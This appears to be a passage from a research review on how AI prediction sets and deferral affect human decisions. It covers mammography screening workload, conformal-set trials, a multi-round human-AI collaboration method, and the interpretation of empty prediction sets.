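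More recalls use up some of the time AI saves. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that an increase in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would raise radiologists' workload from 6.2 to 10.8 person-years. The added work would exceed the time saved by replacing one of the two readers with AI. At the same workload per recall, a 15% increase in recalls would add only about 0.9 person-years.

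A newer approach leaves the decision to the radiologist but adds a rating of how reliable the AI's reading is. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram*, reports that one such tool had a sensitivity of 93% and that 94.6% of its negative results were correct. In ordinary screening, where about 1% of women have cancer, declaring everyone healthy would be correct 99% of the time, so the test sample probably contained far more cancers than usual. Neither figure measures whether radiologists became less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong.

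### Prediction sets as advice

A reviewer who receives a deferred case could also see the model's prediction set. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 450 people and three tasks: recognising objects in briefly shown photographs, identifying emotions in online comments, and classifying names in Wikipedia sentences. Participants received no help, the model's three most likely labels, or a conformal set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of help. People were more accurate with conformal sets than with three labels on all three tasks, and the differences were statistically significant. On the comments, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels.

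The trial did not involve deferral, and its results are less encouraging for a system that defers. Conformal sets helped most when they held a single label, but a system that acts on single-label sets never sends those cases to a person. People were less accurate on cases with larger sets, even when they received no help, so cases that were hard for the model tended to be hard for people too. On two of the three tasks, the model's top label was right more often than people were with a conformal set. For the comments, it was right 67.2% of the time.

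Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested larger sets and unfamiliar images. They asked 600 people to label photographs from 1,000 categories. Participants saw either no predictions, the model's top label, its top ten labels, or a conformal set with a 95% coverage target. The top-label and top-ten displays included the model's probabilities. The researchers made some of the photographs unfamiliar by adding heavy blur, snow or frost.

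The table shows people's accuracy on the unfamiliar images that were hardest for the model. The model's top label was right for none of the images with smaller prediction sets and for 10% of those with larger sets.

| Average set size | No help | Top label | Top ten labels | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

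Conformal sets of about 30 labels nearly doubled people's accuracy. With sets of about 91 labels, people did no better than without help, so Zhang and colleagues suggest it may be better to withhold predictions for such images. On unfamiliar images that were easy for the model, people were less accurate with conformal sets (79.5%) than with the top label alone (89.6%).

Set size was also a poor guide to how hard an image was for people. People working without help were right more than twice as often on the images with larger sets. This is the opposite of the pattern in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, but each row of the table covers only ten images. If the pattern is real, a system that defers the images with the largest sets would not send people the images they find hardest.

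The experiment did not test a severe loss of coverage. Although the images were unfamiliar, 90% of the sets used for the results in the table contained the true label. Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers, writes that they would have had to hand-pick images to make coverage fail as badly as the top label did. The results therefore do not show how people would cope when coverage falls as low as it did in the kidney study, below 25%.

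Even reliable coverage does not determine how accurately people decide. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) uses two simulated decision-makers to show the range. One always recognises the true label if the set contains it, so its accuracy equals coverage. The other picks a label from the set at random. For the unfamiliar images, whose sets held about 91 labels, the first would be right 90% of the time and the second about 1%. Real people were right 51% of the time, but they did just as well without the set. Much of their accuracy therefore probably came from their own knowledge, which neither simulation includes.

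In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) conclude that the value of prediction sets for human decisions "remains elusive". They argue that coverage has no clear connection to what people want from a decision or how they use a set.

Another design asks the person first, before the model can influence them. In Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, the person proposes a set of possible answers and the AI revises it. The AI must rarely remove a true answer that the person included, and must usually add one that the person missed:

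P(true label removed | person included it) ≤ ε

P(true label added | person missed it) ≥ 1 − δ.

The method uses one threshold for labels the person proposed and another for other labels. Suppose a doctor proposes only pneumonia, and the nonconformity scores are 0.7 for pneumonia, 0.3 for heart failure and 0.6 for COPD. If proposed labels need a score of at most 0.9 and other labels at most 0.4, the revised set contains pneumonia and heart failure.

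Noorani and colleagues extend this to a conversation with several rounds and adjust the thresholds after each problem, once the true answer is known. In an online study with picture puzzles, changing the two limits shifted people's accuracy predictably. However, the guarantees cover only the AI's sets, and a person can still choose the wrong answer from a set that contains the right one.

### What an empty set tells a reviewer

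None of these experiments tested how people respond to an empty prediction set. Cresswell and colleagues mention that sets can be empty but do not report separate results for them. The groups of images that Zhang and colleagues showed people had average set sizes from 2.6 to 91 labels. In their wider test data, they counted empty and single-label sets as one group, which had 96.1% coverage, so at most 3.9% of it could have been empty. In both studies, the target coverage was above the model's accuracy, so there was no reason to expect many empty sets.

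The closest evidence is the clinician study, where the deferral message, like an empty prediction set, gave no label. If some clinicians took that message to mean the patient did not have the disease, an empty list of diagnoses could be even more misleading. A doctor might read it as "none of these diseases" when the model may have given two of them similar probabilities.

What a reviewer should be told about an empty prediction set depends on the nonconformity score. If the score measures how typical an input is, the reviewer could be advised to look beyond the known classes. That advice would often mislead them if the score is one minus the label's probability, because many empty sets are then close calls between known classes.

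Fong and Holmes suggested replacing an empty set with the model's probability. This would show when a decision was close, but also which answer the model favours. In an experiment with deferred wildlife photographs, people were less accurate when they saw the model's answer. A figure such as 55% might influence people less, but the experiment showed only the answer and did not test this.

Researchers could test which message best helps reviewers decide by giving them the same deferred cases with a plain deferral notice, an empty set, the model's probabilities, or a warning that the input looks unfamiliar. The cases would need to include both close calls and unfamiliar inputs, because a message that helps with one kind could mislead reviewers about the other.
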